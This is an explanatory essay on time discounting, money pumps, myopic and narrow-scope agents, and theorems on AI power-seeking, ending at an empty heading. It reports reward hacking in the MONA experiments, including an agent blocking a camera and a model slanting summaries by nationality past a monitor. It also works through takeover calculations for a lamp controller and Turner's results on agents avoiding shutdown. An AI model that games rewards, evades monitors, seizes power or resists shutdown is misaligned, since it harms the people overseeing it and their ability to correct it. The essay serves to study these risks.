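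Suppose an agent values what it gets now at u₀, and what it gets one, two and three periods from now at u₁, u₂ and u₃. Its total is

u₀ + b × (d × u₁ + d² × u₂ + d³ × u₃ + …)

Here d is the discount factor for each period of delay, and b is an extra cut that applies to everything except the present. Different values of b and d make an agent short-sighted in very different ways:

| Kind of short-sightedness | b | d | Weight now | 1 period later | 2 periods later | 3 periods later |
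|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Steady discounting | 1 | 0.9 | 1 | 0.9 | 0.81 | 0.73 |
| Present bias | 0.5 | 1 | 1 | 0.5 | 0.5 | 0.5 |
| Complete disregard | 0 | any | 1 | 0 | 0 | 0 |

Economists call discounting by a constant factor per step exponential. With a factor of 0.9, a reward 50 steps away keeps 0.9^50 of its value, or about 0.5 percent. Engineers often discount for convenience, since it keeps total reward finite in a task that never ends, as *Deep Reinforcement Learning* explains. For example, if an agent can earn at most 1 point per step, its discounted total at 0.9 cannot exceed 10.

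A steady discounter can be extremely impatient and still never change its mind. In *The Normative Standard for Future Discounting*, the philosopher Craig Callender gives the example of someone who halves the value of money for each week of delay. Offered $100 now or $110 in a week, they take the $100, because the $110 is worth only $55 to them. If both payments are a week further off, they are worth $50 and $27.50, so the person still prefers the earlier one. Delaying both rewards by the same amount multiplies both values by the same number, so it can't change their order. This is true at any discount factor above zero, even 0.01.

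A present-biased agent with b = 0.5 and d = 1 also prefers $100 now to $110 in a week. But when both payments are a week further off, it values them at $50 and $55, so it plans to wait for the $110. A week later it takes the $100 instead, though it has learned nothing new.

In this field, a myopic agent gives no weight to anything after the current period. That period can be a whole episode, meaning one run of a task from start to finish, so a myopic agent may still plan hundreds of steps ahead within the episode.

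### Laibson's pump

The economist David Laibson turns present bias into a money pump in a set of lecture slides, *Behavioral Agents in General Equilibrium* (2018). His agent, Naif, lives for three days and values c units of consumption at ln c, the natural logarithm of c. Each day it gives later days half weight:

- Day 1: ln c₁ + ½ × (ln c₂ + ln c₃)
- Day 2: ln c₂ + ½ × ln c₃

Naif starts with (3, 2, 1), meaning 3 units for day 1, 2 for day 2 and 1 for day 3. On day 1, a trader offers (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) for this. Naif weighs days 2 and 3 equally at this point, so it accepts a smaller total to get an even split between them. On day 2, it cares twice as much about day 2 as about day 3. The trader now offers (1.84, 0.92) for the remaining (1.46, 1.46), and Naif accepts again. It ends with (2.91, 1.84, 0.92), which is less on every day than it had at the start. The trader keeps about a third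 of a unit.

On day 1, Naif wrongly expects to go on weighing days 2 and 3 equally, so it doesn't foresee the second trade. Economists call such an agent naive, and they call an agent that correctly predicts its own later choices sophisticated. A sophisticated agent with the same preferences knows on day 1 that the first trade will lead to (2.91, 1.84, 0.92). That is worse than (3, 2, 1) by its day-1 standard, so it refuses. On day 2 it holds 2 units for that day and 1 for the next, which is the ratio it then wants, so the trader has no profitable offer.

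### How competition protects a naive agent

Naif can also escape the money pump without foresight if several traders compete for its business. They then have to offer one unit for one unit, because anyone who kept a margin would lose the trade to a rival.

| | One trader | Competing traders |
|---|---|---|
| Start | (3, 2, 1) | (3, 2, 1) |
| After day 1's trade | (2.91, 1.46, 1.46) | (3, 1.5, 1.5) |
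| After day 2's trade | (2.91, 1.84, 0.92) | (3, 2, 1) |

When traders compete, Naif still changes its mind, but it ends with what it had at the start. *Safety in Markets* (Laibson and Yariv, 2007) proves a general version. In a competitive equilibrium, no consumer makes a series of trades that strictly reduces what it started with, whatever it believes about its own future behavior.

Selden and Wei (2015) set out the theorem's conditions in *Changing Tastes and Effective Consistency*. Present and future prices must be known and fixed, and preferences must be time-separable, which means that the value of one day's consumption doesn't depend on consumption on other days. Laibson and Yariv themselves constructed a case that breaks the second condition. On day 1 their agent cares only about day 3, but the more it has on day 2, the more it then spends at day 3's expense. With one choice of the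 constant in their formula, and equal prices on days 2 and 3, an agent that reaches day 2 with 0.8 units leaves 0.2 for day 3, while one that arrives with 0.5 leaves all 0.5. So on day 1 an agent with 0.8 units does best to throw 0.3 away, even in an open market and with perfect foresight, because it has no other way to control what it will do next.

Trading costs also weaken the protection. They make pumps possible again, but only against agents that mispredict their own behavior, according to an earlier version of the work that Yariv and Laibson presented in 2004. Gabrieli and Ghosal add that when preferences change over time, a competitive equilibrium may not exist, so the theorem would then offer no protection.

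Where the protection works, it also hides the bias from anyone who sees only what the agent consumes. Selden and Wei show that an agent like Naif, with logarithmic values, consumes exactly what some agent with unchanging preferences would consume. In the three-day example, that other agent gives days 1, 2 and 3 fixed weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3. With 6 units to divide at equal prices, it chooses (3, 2, 1), just as Naif does.

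A penalty for impatience also doesn't prove that an agent is inconsistent. *Competitive Credit and Present Bias* (Chatterjee and Garrett, 2026) models a borrower whose discount factor varies randomly from one period to the next. The borrower plans for every possible value and sticks to the plan. Even when it predicts its own patience correctly, competing lenders give it worse terms whenever it turns out to be impatient and wants its money early. Chatterjee and Garrett find that when the borrower's predictions are correct, no regulator facing the same constraints as the lenders could make it better off.

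### When nothing is lost but every self is worse off

Competition prevents the loss of resources but not every bad result. Laibson's other case starts from (2.5, 2, 1.5). With competing traders, the agent moves to (3, 1.5, 1.5) on day 1 and to (3, 2, 1) on day 2. The total is 6 units throughout. To see who gains, treat the agent on each day as a separate chooser with its own preferences, one of a series of successive selves:

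| Self | Value of (2.5, 2, 1.5) | Value of (3, 2, 1) |
|---|---|---|
| Day 1 | 1.466 | 1.445 |
| Day 2 | 0.896 | 0.693 |
| Day 3 | 0.405 | 0 |

Every self prefers the original allocation, but a sophisticated agent also ends up with (3, 2, 1), and not by mistake. If it refused to trade on day 1, its day-2 self would swap a third of a unit of day 3's consumption for more on day 2, giving (2.5, 2.33, 1.17). By the day-1 standard that is worth only 1.417, so (3, 2, 1) is the best the day-1 self can achieve. It can't keep the original allocation because it can't stop its day-2 self from trading.

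A binding contract would solve the problem, and Laibson notes that a sophisticated agent would want one. But he warns that the contract would have to cover many contingencies, that a third party might undo it, and that an irreversible mistake could be harmful.

A single trader also has a new way to make money from the agent. Suppose the trader's only offer on day 1 is a contract that blocks the day-2 swap, at a price of 0.1 units. With the contract, the agent gets (2.4, 2, 1.5), worth 1.425 by its day-1 standard. Without it, the agent expects 1.417, so it pays. It now has less than it started with, although it would have lost nothing by refusing every offer on both days. The contract works despite the agent's foresight, like the upfront pump against circular preferences in *A Simpler, More Compelling Money Pump with Foresight* (Gustafsson and Rabinowicz, 2020). But that pump requires preferences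 that stay the same throughout, whereas this agent pays because its preferences will change.

### A pump across episodes

A myopic agent is easier to exploit than Naif because it can be exploited without having false beliefs. Suppose an agent cares only about points in the current episode. It receives 10 credits at the start of each of five episodes, and unspent credits carry over. Each credit buys one point. In each of the first four episodes, the agent has only enough work to use 6 credits, but in the fifth it can use as many as it has. At the end of each of the first four episodes, a trader offers one point for all the leftover credits, and the agent accepts.

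| Episode | Credits at start, if it saves | Points | Credits at start, if it sells | Points |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 10 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 2 | 14 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 3 | 18 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 4 | 22 | 6 | 10 | 7 |
| 5 | 26 | 26 | 10 | 10 |
| Total | | 50 | | 38 |

From the second episode on, the agent starts each episode poorer than if it had saved. In total, the trader gives the agent 4 points for 16 credits that would have bought 16 points.

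Competition also helps here. If a credit will still buy a point later, rival traders should bid the price of each batch of 4 credits up to 4 points. The agent would then earn 10 points in every episode, 50 in all. It would still save nothing, but it would no longer sell its credits for less than they were worth.

### Whose loss it is

Naif's pump harms Naif by the standard of the self that made the first trade. On day 1 Naif valued (3, 2, 1) at 1.445, and by the same standard what it ends up with is worth only about 1.33. In the credit seller's case, by contrast, each of the first four choosers gets 7 points instead of 6, and the fifth does as well as it can with the 10 credits it has. The loss of 12 points appears only in the total over all five episodes, which no chooser in the example adds up.

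One response is that nobody has acted irrationally. Brian Hedden defends a view of this kind in *Options and Diachronic Tragedy* (2013). He argues that an agent's options are only the decisions it can make now, so none of the choosers ever had the option of refusing the trader in all four episodes. He discusses Derek Parfit's case of a 20-year-old Russian nobleman with left-wing views who expects to be right-wing by middle age. The nobleman can sign a contract that will send $50,000 of his future inheritance to left-wing causes, and at 60 he will be able to give $50,000 to right-wing causes. The two gifts would cancel out, and at both ages he would rather make neither than both. But at each age he has reason to make that age's gift whatever he does at the other, so he makes both. Hedden holds that preferences aren't irrational just because they lead to such a result.

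DiGiovanni, in *Against dynamic consistency*, extends the same reasoning to selves that share all their values. On this view, an earlier self is another agent that the present self may need to coordinate with. The present self can make commitments or turn down an offer based on what it predicts a later self will do, but it has no duty to salvage a sequence of choices that an earlier self has already spoiled.

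The opposite response is that the program is a single agent with a single balance, and that a trader has been draining that balance. People who hold this view can point out that warning the program would not help, because it will sell its credits even if it is told exactly what they will be worth in the fifth episode. The credit seller's pump therefore passes Gustafsson's test, which requires that the exploiter know nothing the agent doesn't. Naif's pump fails the test because the trader has to know that Naif will change its mind, and Naif doesn't know this.

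But calling this irrational assumes that the program ought to care about later episodes. Callender quotes the philosopher Henry Sidgwick, who thought a person's feelings next year should matter as much to them as their feelings next minute. Anyone who agrees with Sidgwick can fault the credit seller without mentioning a trader, and there is no reason to add up the five episodes unless one agrees with him. The pump therefore can't establish that an agent should have a long time horizon, because it counts as a pump only if the agent should already have one.

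An agent with a constant discount factor of 0.2 per episode also ends with 38 points, the same as the myopic agent. It values 4 credits saved at the end of the fourth episode at 4 × 0.2 = 0.8 points, and credits saved earlier at even less, so it takes the trader's point every time. This happens even though its plan never changes and its preferences can satisfy all four conditions for expected utility.

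The definition of resource coherence has to allow for this, because it measures gain by the agent's own standard. The credit seller is resource-coherent if judged by each episode's points, since it gains from every trade, but not if judged by total points over five episodes. Whoever applies the definition has to choose the time span first, and the idea of avoiding waste doesn't determine that choice.

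### Whether steady discounting is the rational standard

Many economists conclude from pumps like Laibson's that rational agents discount exponentially. Callender traces this view to a 1955 article by Robert Strotz. Readers usually take Strotz to have proved that only an exponential discounter will still endorse its plan whenever it reconsiders. Any other discounter will eventually reverse a preference, and a trader could in principle exploit the reversal.

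Callender thinks the argument is flawed. Many people prefer $100 now to $120 in a week, but also prefer $120 in a year and a week to $100 in a year. They hold both preferences at the same time, about different pairs of options, so they haven't changed their minds, though experimenters often treat this as a reversal. They will reverse a preference only if, a year from now, they are as impatient about waiting a week as they are today. An agent that attaches its weights to calendar dates need never reverse. The agent with weights of 1, 2/3 and 1/3 for days 1, 2 and 3 doesn't discount exponentially, but on day 2 it still gives day 2 twice the weight of day 3, as it planned.

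The few studies that question people at two different times suggest that people can reverse a preference without discounting non-exponentially. Callender cites one from rural Nigeria in which 43.4 percent of participants reversed a preference, but only about half of those also showed non-exponential discounting. Some had unexpectedly lost income, which is a good reason to change one's mind. Callender also doubts that being exploitable in principle is a defect, because a trader would have to know that someone was going to change their mind, and at what prices, and such traders are rare.

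Even if Callender is wrong and rational agents must discount exponentially, they could still use any discount factor, though they could not be present-biased. Callender notes that an exponential discounter may care only about the moment and plan a course that leads to certain ruin. So even the strongest argument that agents must discount exponentially to avoid exploitation allows an agent that gives next week a thousandth of the weight it gives today.

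### Training AI to be short-sighted

Some researchers want AI systems to be myopic. Farquhar, Varma and colleagues (2025), in *MONA*, propose a method for preventing reward hacking, in which a system earns a high score by means its designers wouldn't want. Ordinary reinforcement learning adjusts a system to maximize the sum of its present and future rewards, so the system can learn to set up a trick at one step and profit from it later. MONA stands for "myopic optimization with non-myopic approval". It trains the system only on the reward for its current step, which is equivalent to a discount factor of zero. Foresight comes from an overseer, who adds a bonus for actions that seem likely to be useful later:

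score for a step = immediate reward + overseer's approval

Farquhar and colleagues prove that such training gives the system no incentive to control later states or later rewards. It therefore has no incentive to stockpile resources for later steps unless the overseer approves of stockpiling. The overseer can also protect the system from traders. In the credits example, an overseer who knew about the fifth episode could award 2 points for keeping the leftover credits. The agent would then refuse the trader's 1 point while still caring only about the current episode.

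Farquhar and colleagues compared MONA with ordinary reinforcement learning in three settings. In the first, a language model wrote tests for a program and then wrote the program. With ordinary training, it learned to write tests that were correct but too easy, and its programs scored well on those tests but failed better ones. With MONA, its measured score was lower but its programs worked better. In the second setting, a model summarized loan applications and then decided on them from the summary alone. It wasn't supposed to use nationality, but the researchers had designed the data so that nationality perfectly predicted the right answer. With ordinary training, the model learned to describe the same finances more or less favorably depending on nationality, and a monitor didn't catch this. With MONA, it scored about as well as was possible without using nationality.

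The third setting was a small grid where an agent had to push one box into a hole. Under ordinary training, it learned to block a camera with one box so that it could score with both. The longer its optimization horizon, the more likely it was to cheat. But when the overseer's foresight was poor, the agent needed a longer horizon to do the task at all.

Farquhar and colleagues accept that a MONA system will almost by definition get less measured reward than one trained in the ordinary way, and that it can't easily learn good strategies its overseers don't understand. Their example is a move by the Go program AlphaGo that experts first took for a blunder and later called brilliant. For this reason, they advised against using MONA on the systems of 2025. The method doesn't stop one-step cheating, and multi-step cheating came back when the researchers based approval on the outcome of a simulated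 continuation instead of the overseer's judgment. Myopic training also doesn't guarantee a myopic system. Language models trained to predict one word at a time still write coherent paragraphs, and a model may have longer-term aims from another source.

A later experiment on the same grid, Heath's *Extending MONA in Camera Dropbox* (2026), suggests that the overseer is the hard part. In the original published runs, the ordinary agent cheated 91.5 percent of the time, while the MONA agent never cheated and did the task as intended 99.9 percent of the time. Heath replaced the perfect overseer with one that had to learn from examples what to approve. In the best run, the agent still never cheated, but it did the task as intended only 11.9 percent of the time. Heath points out that an agent that fails at nearly everything has little opportunity to cheat. His training runs were also hundreds of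 times shorter than the original ones, and he ran most configurations only once.

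## How much of the world a goal covers

Goal scope is how much of the world an agent's goals are about. Making an agent short-sighted doesn't narrow this scope, since an agent that gives no weight to tomorrow could still care about what happens everywhere in the world today. The argument from efficiency to power-seeking needs either a wide scope or a narrow goal that calls for wide-ranging action.

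### Scope, horizon, strength and reach

The model universe of Benson-Tilsen and Soares, which consists of separate regions, allows an exact definition. The agent's utility is a sum with one term for each region:

U(s) = U₁(s₁) + U₂(s₂) + … + Uₙ(sₙ)

Here sᵢ is the final state of region i. The agent is indifferent to region i if Uᵢ has the same value whatever state the region is in. Its goal scope is the set of regions to which it isn't indifferent. A region is in that set if the agent would give up anything to get one outcome rather than another that differs only in that region. Everything else has to stay fixed, because an agent that doesn't care about a coal mine itself may still pay to keep it open if the coal heats its house.

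Time horizon is about when outcomes matter, not where. Any scope can go with any horizon:

| | Short horizon | Long horizon |
|---|---|---|
| Narrow scope | Keep one greenhouse warm until morning | Keep one painting from fading for 500 years |
| Wide scope | Keep a continent's power grid stable for the next minute | Keep the world's oceans clean for 1,000 years |

All four agents can be resource-coherent. Richard Ngo's *AGI safety from first principles* (2020) groups distance and time as "scale", one of six traits that he thinks make a system goal-directed. But distance and time limit an agent differently. The grid controller has no use for a plan that takes a year, while the painting's guardian might.

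Strength of desire is how much an agent would give up for its goal. The guardian might spend everything it has on one painting, while a donor who cares about strangers in every country might give them ten dollars a year. Reach is how much of the world an agent acts on in pursuing its goal. The donor's goal covers the whole world, but the donor acts only by writing a check at home, while the greenhouse agent, whose goal covers one building, may use gas piped in from another country.

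### Trading inside one room

Suppose an agent cares only about the contents of one room, where each book is worth 2 to it and each chair is worth 5. It accepts a trade only if the total value goes up. If it starts with 10 books and 2 chairs, worth 30, no series of trades can leave it with 10 books and 1 chair, worth 25. The proof requires no assumption about the rest of the world. Coherence constrains how the agent trades off the things it cares about, but doesn't require it to care about anything else.

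One reply is that such an agent will let others take everything outside the room, which looks like waste. Suppose a neighbor fences off an empty lot next door that nobody owns. The agent has used up nothing and accepted no losing trade, so it is still resource-coherent. If it owned the lot and gave it away, it would have fewer resources and no gain, so it would not be resource-coherent. It would also be worse off by its own standard if it could have traded the lot for something it values. If someone would have traded 40 books for the lot and the room has space for them, the agent has lost 80 units of utility. If the shelves are full and the agent has no use for more books, it has lost no utility.

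Benson-Tilsen and Soares's model supports a stronger warning. According to MIRI's *New paper* (2015), a summary of their work, a powerful agent that can use more resources would leave humans alone only if it valued the state of the places where they live. Benson-Tilsen and Soares add that even this might not protect those places. The agents in their model trade with others only while trade gains them more than force would. But the warning may not apply to the agent with full shelves, because it has no use for more books.

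### The street corner and the sun

A goal about a small part of the world can still give a system reason to act on much more of it. In an example from an online discussion, a controller's only goal is to keep one street corner at a constant light level, which the sun disrupts every day. One participant replied that an engineer would ask for light within an acceptable range, which might lead to street lamps that also provide shade, but not to a controller that tries to destroy the sun. Another answered that a range makes little difference, because people might still remove the lamp or use up energy it will need later. On this view, the controller has reason to get rid of people and harvest the universe's resources to keep the corner lit for a trillion years.

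Each of them is right about some controllers. The wide plan makes sense only if the goal is open-ended in precision or duration and wide means use fewer resources than narrow ones.

The first factor is how precise the goal is. The sun helps if the corner needs at least a certain amount of light. But if it needs exactly that amount, and any reduction in flicker is an improvement, the controller can always use better equipment. It would still build a roof rather than attack the sun, because a roof takes far fewer resources.

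For duration, suppose each year of light is worth 1 unit to the controller, and each year there is a 2 percent chance that the city council removes the lamp for good. The controller can do nothing, give up 1 unit to sign a maintenance agreement that cuts the yearly risk to 0.1 percent, or give up 20 units to seize control of the city, which we assume always eliminates the risk. For each option, the table adds the units given up to the expected years of light lost.

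| Years that count | Do nothing | Sign the agreement | Seize the city | Cheapest plan |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 5 | 0.3 | 1.0 | 20 | Do nothing |
| 100 | 57.5 | 5.9 | 20 | Sign the agreement |
| 1,000 | 951.0 | 369.3 | 20 | Seize the city |

All three controllers have goals about the same street corner. The five-year controller can lose at most 5 years of light, so it would never give up 20 to protect them. The hundred-year controller has much more to lose, but the agreement protects most of it with little sacrifice. Only the thousand-year controller seizes the city, and it too would sign the agreement if that cut the yearly risk to 0.001 percent, because its total loss would then be about 6. A controller with no end date would give up any finite amount to remove the remaining risk, because under any fixed yearly risk the lamp will eventually be lost.

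A goal can look bounded and still have no limit on effort. Arbital's encyclopedia entry *Task (AI goal)* defines a task as a goal that an AI can satisfy as fully as possible in a bounded part of space, in limited time and with limited effort. In the entry's example, an enchanted broomstick has to fill one cauldron by 1 pm, but it floods the workshop because more water always makes success slightly more certain. The entry also warns that an AI without an open-ended goal can have a component with one, such as a lamp controller with a component that tries to improve its use of memory as far as possible.

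Someone in the street-corner discussion proposed a deliberately bounded goal. It gives full credit for light anywhere within a band, counts only the next five years, and subtracts a penalty that rises steeply with resource use. A controller with this goal would still take asteroids into account, but it would drop any precaution whose penalty outweighed the light it was likely to save. As with budget caps, the penalty has to cover the resources that the controller's helpers use.

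Designers can also make influence over the outside world useless to an AI by ensuring that it comes too late to serve the AI's goal. In *Asymptotically Unambitious Artificial General Intelligence*, Cohen, Vellambi and Hutter (2020) describe an AI called BoMAI that runs on a disconnected computer in a sealed room with a human operator. It prints text on a screen, and the operator types replies and rewards. BoMAI cares only about its reward in the current episode. If the operator presses the button to open the door, the episode ends before the door opens, and BoMAI gets zero reward for any remaining steps. So by the time its words can affect anything outside, it has already received every reward it cares about.

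Cohen and colleagues prove, under an assumption about how BoMAI models the world, that in the long run it probably has no incentive to seek outside power, and that it eventually earns at least as much reward as a human mentor would. Nobody could run BoMAI as written, since it would have to simulate the entire world, but it is a good counterexample to the idea that a highly competent agent will act on much of the world however narrow its goal is. The counterexample depends on the sealed room, because with an internet connection the same agent might find a far-reaching plan that increased its reward before the episode ended.

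### Why distant goals compete for the same things

Wentworth argues that agents with very different distant goals would want the same means, because most details of a thing have no predictable effect on anything far from it. More than a few microns from a transistor, it matters only whether the transistor is on or off, not its exact voltage. The gravity between distant stars depends on quantities such as their total mass and position, not on the movement of gas inside them. Let X be everything about some nearby thing and f(X) the small part that has effects far away. An agent whose goals are all about distant things then has no reason to control more of X than f(X).

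Wentworth's example is a strategy game. Given enough time, players can move their units anywhere and rebuild any building, so the current layout has little effect on what they can do much later. The amount of resources each player has does have a lasting effect, so players with completely different plans for the end of the game compete for the same resources from the start.

This idea may also supply the measuring stick that coherence arguments need. Wentworth suggests replacing money with the few nearby quantities that have distant effects, because an agent that throws away control over them will do worse at almost any distant goal.

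The argument still has to assume that the agent has a distant goal. An agent that cares how the books are arranged on one shelf cares about X itself. Even a distant goal may require only a little of f(X). For example, an agent that wants exactly 100 widgets made on the other side of the world needs only enough money for 100 widgets. The number of important quantities is also uncertain. Wentworth's later *Information at a distance is mediated by deterministic constraints* supports the view that only certain quantities carry information over long distances, but the discussion there treats their small number as a further condition.

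### Whether training would widen an AI's goals

Ngo argues that the usual argument for expecting power-seeking applies only to agents whose goals are large enough in scale to benefit from it. He expects training tasks to be smaller and shorter than much of the work people want AI to do, so training won't directly select for large-scale goals. But he thinks the goals an AI learns will probably extend to larger scales anyway.

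Ngo's main evidence is that some people now spend their lives trying to influence the other side of the world or events centuries away, even though natural selection never favored humans who cared about either. An AI might similarly carry its attitudes over from a simulation to the much larger real world. An AI that was always rewarded for gathering resources might learn to want as many as possible, and one trained against opponents might keep trying to outdo them at any scale. Ngo also expects developers to extend AIs' goals in this way, because an AI running a company would have to weigh worldwide consequences over years or decades.

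Suppose developers train the lamp controller on one simulated corner. It could learn to keep that corner lit, to keep every corner lit, or to get good readings from every light sensor it can find. All three goals earn the same score in training, and an agent with any of them can be coherent, so which one it learns must depend on something else about the training.

The human case shows that selection in a small setting can produce large goals, but it is only one case. Ngo notes that people also inherited short-term drives, including a drive toward power, so it is hard to tell how much of their power-seeking comes from reasoning about large goals. Humans took over the planet without anyone planning centuries ahead, through many individuals each making a slightly better tool or exploring slightly farther. Ngo therefore takes seriously the possibility that even superintelligent AI would care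 less than humans do about large-scale goals.

### Comparing takeover with the best alternative

Even an agent that would benefit from power may have a better option than seizing it. Joe Carlsmith, in *When should we worry about AI power-seeking?* (2025), compares an AI's best "rogue" option, one that seeks power in problematic and unintended ways, with its best ordinary option. His example is an employee considering hacking her company's payment system. Her choice depends not only on whether she could use the money, but also on how satisfied she is with her job, how she feels about stealing, how likely she is to succeed, and how much she fears getting caught.

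In a simple version of this comparison, going rogue is the better choice if

p × A + (1 − p) × F − I > S

Here p is the chance that the attempt succeeds, A is the value of the result if it does, and F is the value of the result if it fails. I is how much the agent dislikes what it would have to do along the way, and S is the value of the agent's best ordinary option.

In another version of the lamp controller example, seizing the city takes no resources but may fail, and the council removes the lamp at once if it does. The five-year controller expects 4.71 years of light if it does nothing and would get 5 if it succeeded, so it needs a chance of success above 94 percent. The thousand-year controller expects a net 631 years or so of light from the agreement and would get 1,000 if it succeeded, so it needs only a chance above 63 percent. Even if success were certain, a dislike of seizing cities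 equivalent to losing 0.3 years of light would stop the five-year controller.

Carlsmith thinks the classic argument for AI risk gets much of its force from imagining an AI that can take over very easily and in many different ways. Then p is close to 1, F hardly matters, and the AI can probably find a route that avoids whatever it dislikes. The only remaining condition is A > S, which even the five-year controller meets, since 5 is more than 4.71. A narrow goal therefore gives little protection against an agent that can take over very easily. Carlsmith finds it disturbingly plausible that an AI could have this much advantage if AI capabilities rise very fast. But he thinks people may be able to prevent it, partly because somewhat weaker AI systems could help guard against the strongest one. Where takeover is hard, showing that an AI has some use for power doesn't settle whether it would try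 to take over, or how much power it would seek, a question Thorstad also raises in *What power seeking theorems do not show*.

The agent also needs enough time to get power and use it. An AI that has ten minutes to finish a coding task might benefit from hacking into more computers, but may not have time. Carlsmith sees no strong commercial case for AI with an unlimited time horizon, although a job such as helping a company grow over five years requires a fairly long one. Developers could still create an unlimited horizon by accident. If they train an AI to be harmless, it might learn that harmlessness includes minimizing harm in the distant future.

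## Theorems about optimal policies compared with coherence arguments

Whether an agent seeks power depends heavily on its goal. The thousand-year lamp controller seizes the city, for example, but the five-year one doesn't. Nobody knows what goals an advanced AI system would have, so some researchers have asked what share of all possible goals would give an agent a reason to gain power or avoid shutdown. Coherence arguments are about whether a single agent's choices fit together, whereas these researchers assume they do and vary the goal.

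### Counting goals

In *Optimal Policies Tend To Seek Power*, Turner, Smith and colleagues (2021) carried out such a count for Markov decision processes, the models that engineers extend with cost limits. They held the environment fixed and varied the reward function, which sets the reward for being in each state. They represented a highly intelligent agent with an optimal policy, one that earns as much total reward as possible.

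A case with four outcomes shows how the argument works. Suppose an agent can either shut down, which leads to one outcome, or stay on and choose between three others, A, B and C. If the value of each outcome is drawn independently from the same distribution, and ties practically never happen, each of the four is equally likely to be the best. Staying on is therefore the right choice for 3/4 of goals.

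The argument also works without random draws. Any four different values, say 9, 5, 2 and 1, can be assigned to the four outcomes in 24 ways. Shutdown gets the 9 in 6 of them, and A, B or C gets it in the other 18. Swapping shutdown's value with A's turns a goal that favors shutdown into one that favors staying on, and swapping with B's or C's instead gives two more.

Turner and colleagues define "most" using such swaps. One action is better than another for most goals if, for any set of values, at least as many ways of assigning those values favor the first action as favor the second. They prove that this holds whenever the options after the first action include a relabeled copy of those after the second, and the agent cannot reach either set of options any other way.

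"At least as many" leaves room for ties, which matter for agents that are easy to satisfy:

| Values to assign | Staying on is better | Both are equally good | Shutting down is better |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9, 5, 2, 1 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 0, 0, 0 | 3/4 | 0 | 1/4 |
| 1, 1, 0, 0 | 1/2 | 1/2 | 0 |
| 1, 1, 1, 0 | 1/4 | 3/4 | 0 |

The theorem holds in every row. But in three-quarters of cases, an agent that is satisfied with three of the four outcomes gains nothing by staying on. If staying on had even a small downside, the agent would usually shut down.

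### Power as average achievable value

Turner and colleagues define power as the ability to achieve a range of goals. Let V_R(s) be the highest total reward that an agent starting in state s can get under the reward function R, with later rewards discounted by a factor d per step. The agent's power in s is then

power(s) = ((1 − d)/d) × the average over R of [V_R(s) − R(s)]

Subtracting R(s) removes the reward for already being in s, which the agent can't affect. The fraction in front converts a total over an endless future into an amount per step, so power doesn't grow without limit as d approaches 1.

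Suppose rewards are equally likely to fall anywhere between 0 and 1. An agent that has shut down receives the same single draw at every step, so its power is 1/2. An agent that can move to A, B or C and remain there gets the largest of three draws, which averages 3/4.

An optimal agent need not seek power, as Turner and colleagues show with a counterexample. One action leads to a position from which the agent can reach three final outcomes, and another leads more directly to two of those three. The first position has more power, 3/4 against 2/3, yet moving there is optimal for only a third of goals, because an agent that wants either of the other two outcomes can reach it more directly through the second action.

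This kind of power is also different from the kind that worries people. Levinstein and Rushing (2023), in *Robustness and Resource Control*, distinguish three meanings of the word:

- control over resources that matter to humanity
- being well placed to achieve one particular goal even if circumstances change
- being well placed to achieve many different goals

Turner and colleagues' definition belongs with the last of these. Levinstein and Rushing expect an AI with a distant goal to seek robustness, much as a traveler carries taxi money in case the bus breaks down. But what makes a plan robust depends on the goal, and money is of little use to someone who wants to become a monk. So they are unsure whether an AI that seeks robustness would try to control the resources people depend on. They put the chance of power-seeking that threatens humanity's existence at about 25 percent.

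### How delay changes the count

So far, staying on has cost the agent nothing. Suppose instead that it delays the payoff by one step and that the agent gets nothing while it waits. Let x be the value of shutdown and M the highest value among A, B and C. The agent stays on only if

d × M > x

If values are uniform between 0 and 1, the chance that x falls below any number in that range equals that number. So for a given M, staying on is better with probability d × M. Since M averages 0.75, the share of goals for which staying on is better is 0.75 × d.

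| Discount factor, d | Share of goals that favor staying on |
|---|---|
| 1 | 0.75 |
| 0.9 | 0.675 |
| 2/3 | 0.5 |
| 0.5 | 0.375 |
| 0.1 | 0.075 |

Below a discount factor of 2/3, shutdown is optimal for most goals. The agents in the bottom rows are as consistent as those at the top and face the same four outcomes, but they are less patient.

These numbers are consistent with the theorem, which requires a symmetry that the delay breaks. Shutting down gives a reward immediately, while staying on gives one only later, so the options after staying on no longer include an exact copy of the shutdown option. Turner and colleagues acknowledge that such symmetry is hard to find in realistic environments. Their more widely applicable result covers agents that maximize average reward per step over an endless run, where a delay doesn't lower the average. For any given state that such an agent could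 remain in forever, most goals are better served by ending up somewhere else. Shutdown is one of these states, so the agent tends to avoid it.

Turner and colleagues prove no comparable result about acquiring resources. In an earlier version of the paper, they stated as a theorem that farsighted optimal agents usually acquire resources. In the published version, they only conjecture this, for discount factors close to 1.

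### How the two routes connect

Turner later showed that these counts also apply to coherent preferences over outcomes, which therefore tend to favor keeping options open to the same degree as utility functions do. If an agent's preferences satisfy the four conditions for expected utility, they determine its utility function except for the zero point and units. Relabeling the outcomes in its preferences relabels them in its utility function in the same way. So if 18 of the 24 rearranged utility functions favor staying on, 18 of the 24 rearranged preference orderings do too.

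Consistent preferences over complete histories of actions and observations have no general bias toward staying on or shutting down. To see why, suppose the agent first chooses whether to shut down and then presses one of three buttons. If it stays on, the buttons lead to outcomes A, B and C. If it shuts down, the formal model still has it choose a button, but the button has no effect.

| What the goal is about | Possibilities after shutdown | Possibilities after staying on | Share of goals that favor staying on |
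|---|---|---|---|
| The final state | 1 | 3 | 3/4 |
| The complete history | 3 | 3 | 1/2 |

A history includes which button the agent pressed, so three ways of being shut down count as three different histories. This is the statistical counterpart of Shah's objection that any behavior fits some goal about histories.

Both rows describe consistent agents, so consistency can't explain the tilt toward staying on. The tilt comes from the environment, where more final states are reachable if the agent stays on, and from the assumption that goals are spread evenly over those states. Turner concludes that coherent preferences are evidence that an agent would rather stay on and keep its options open, but only when the outcomes are of a kind the theorems cover.

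The results don't even require optimal choice. *Parametrically Retargetable Decision-Makers Tend To Seek Power* (Turner and Tadepalli, 2022) extends them to a range of ways of making decisions, from optimal to random. The key condition is that the decision-maker is retargetable, meaning roughly that changing its goal can redirect its choice to other outcomes. In the four-outcome case, an agent that always picks the lowest-value outcome also stays on for 3/4 of goals, and an agent that picks one of the four outcomes uniformly at random stays on 3/4 of the time. Since random choice produces the same tendency, it is hard to attribute the tendency to coherence.

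### When the odds are even

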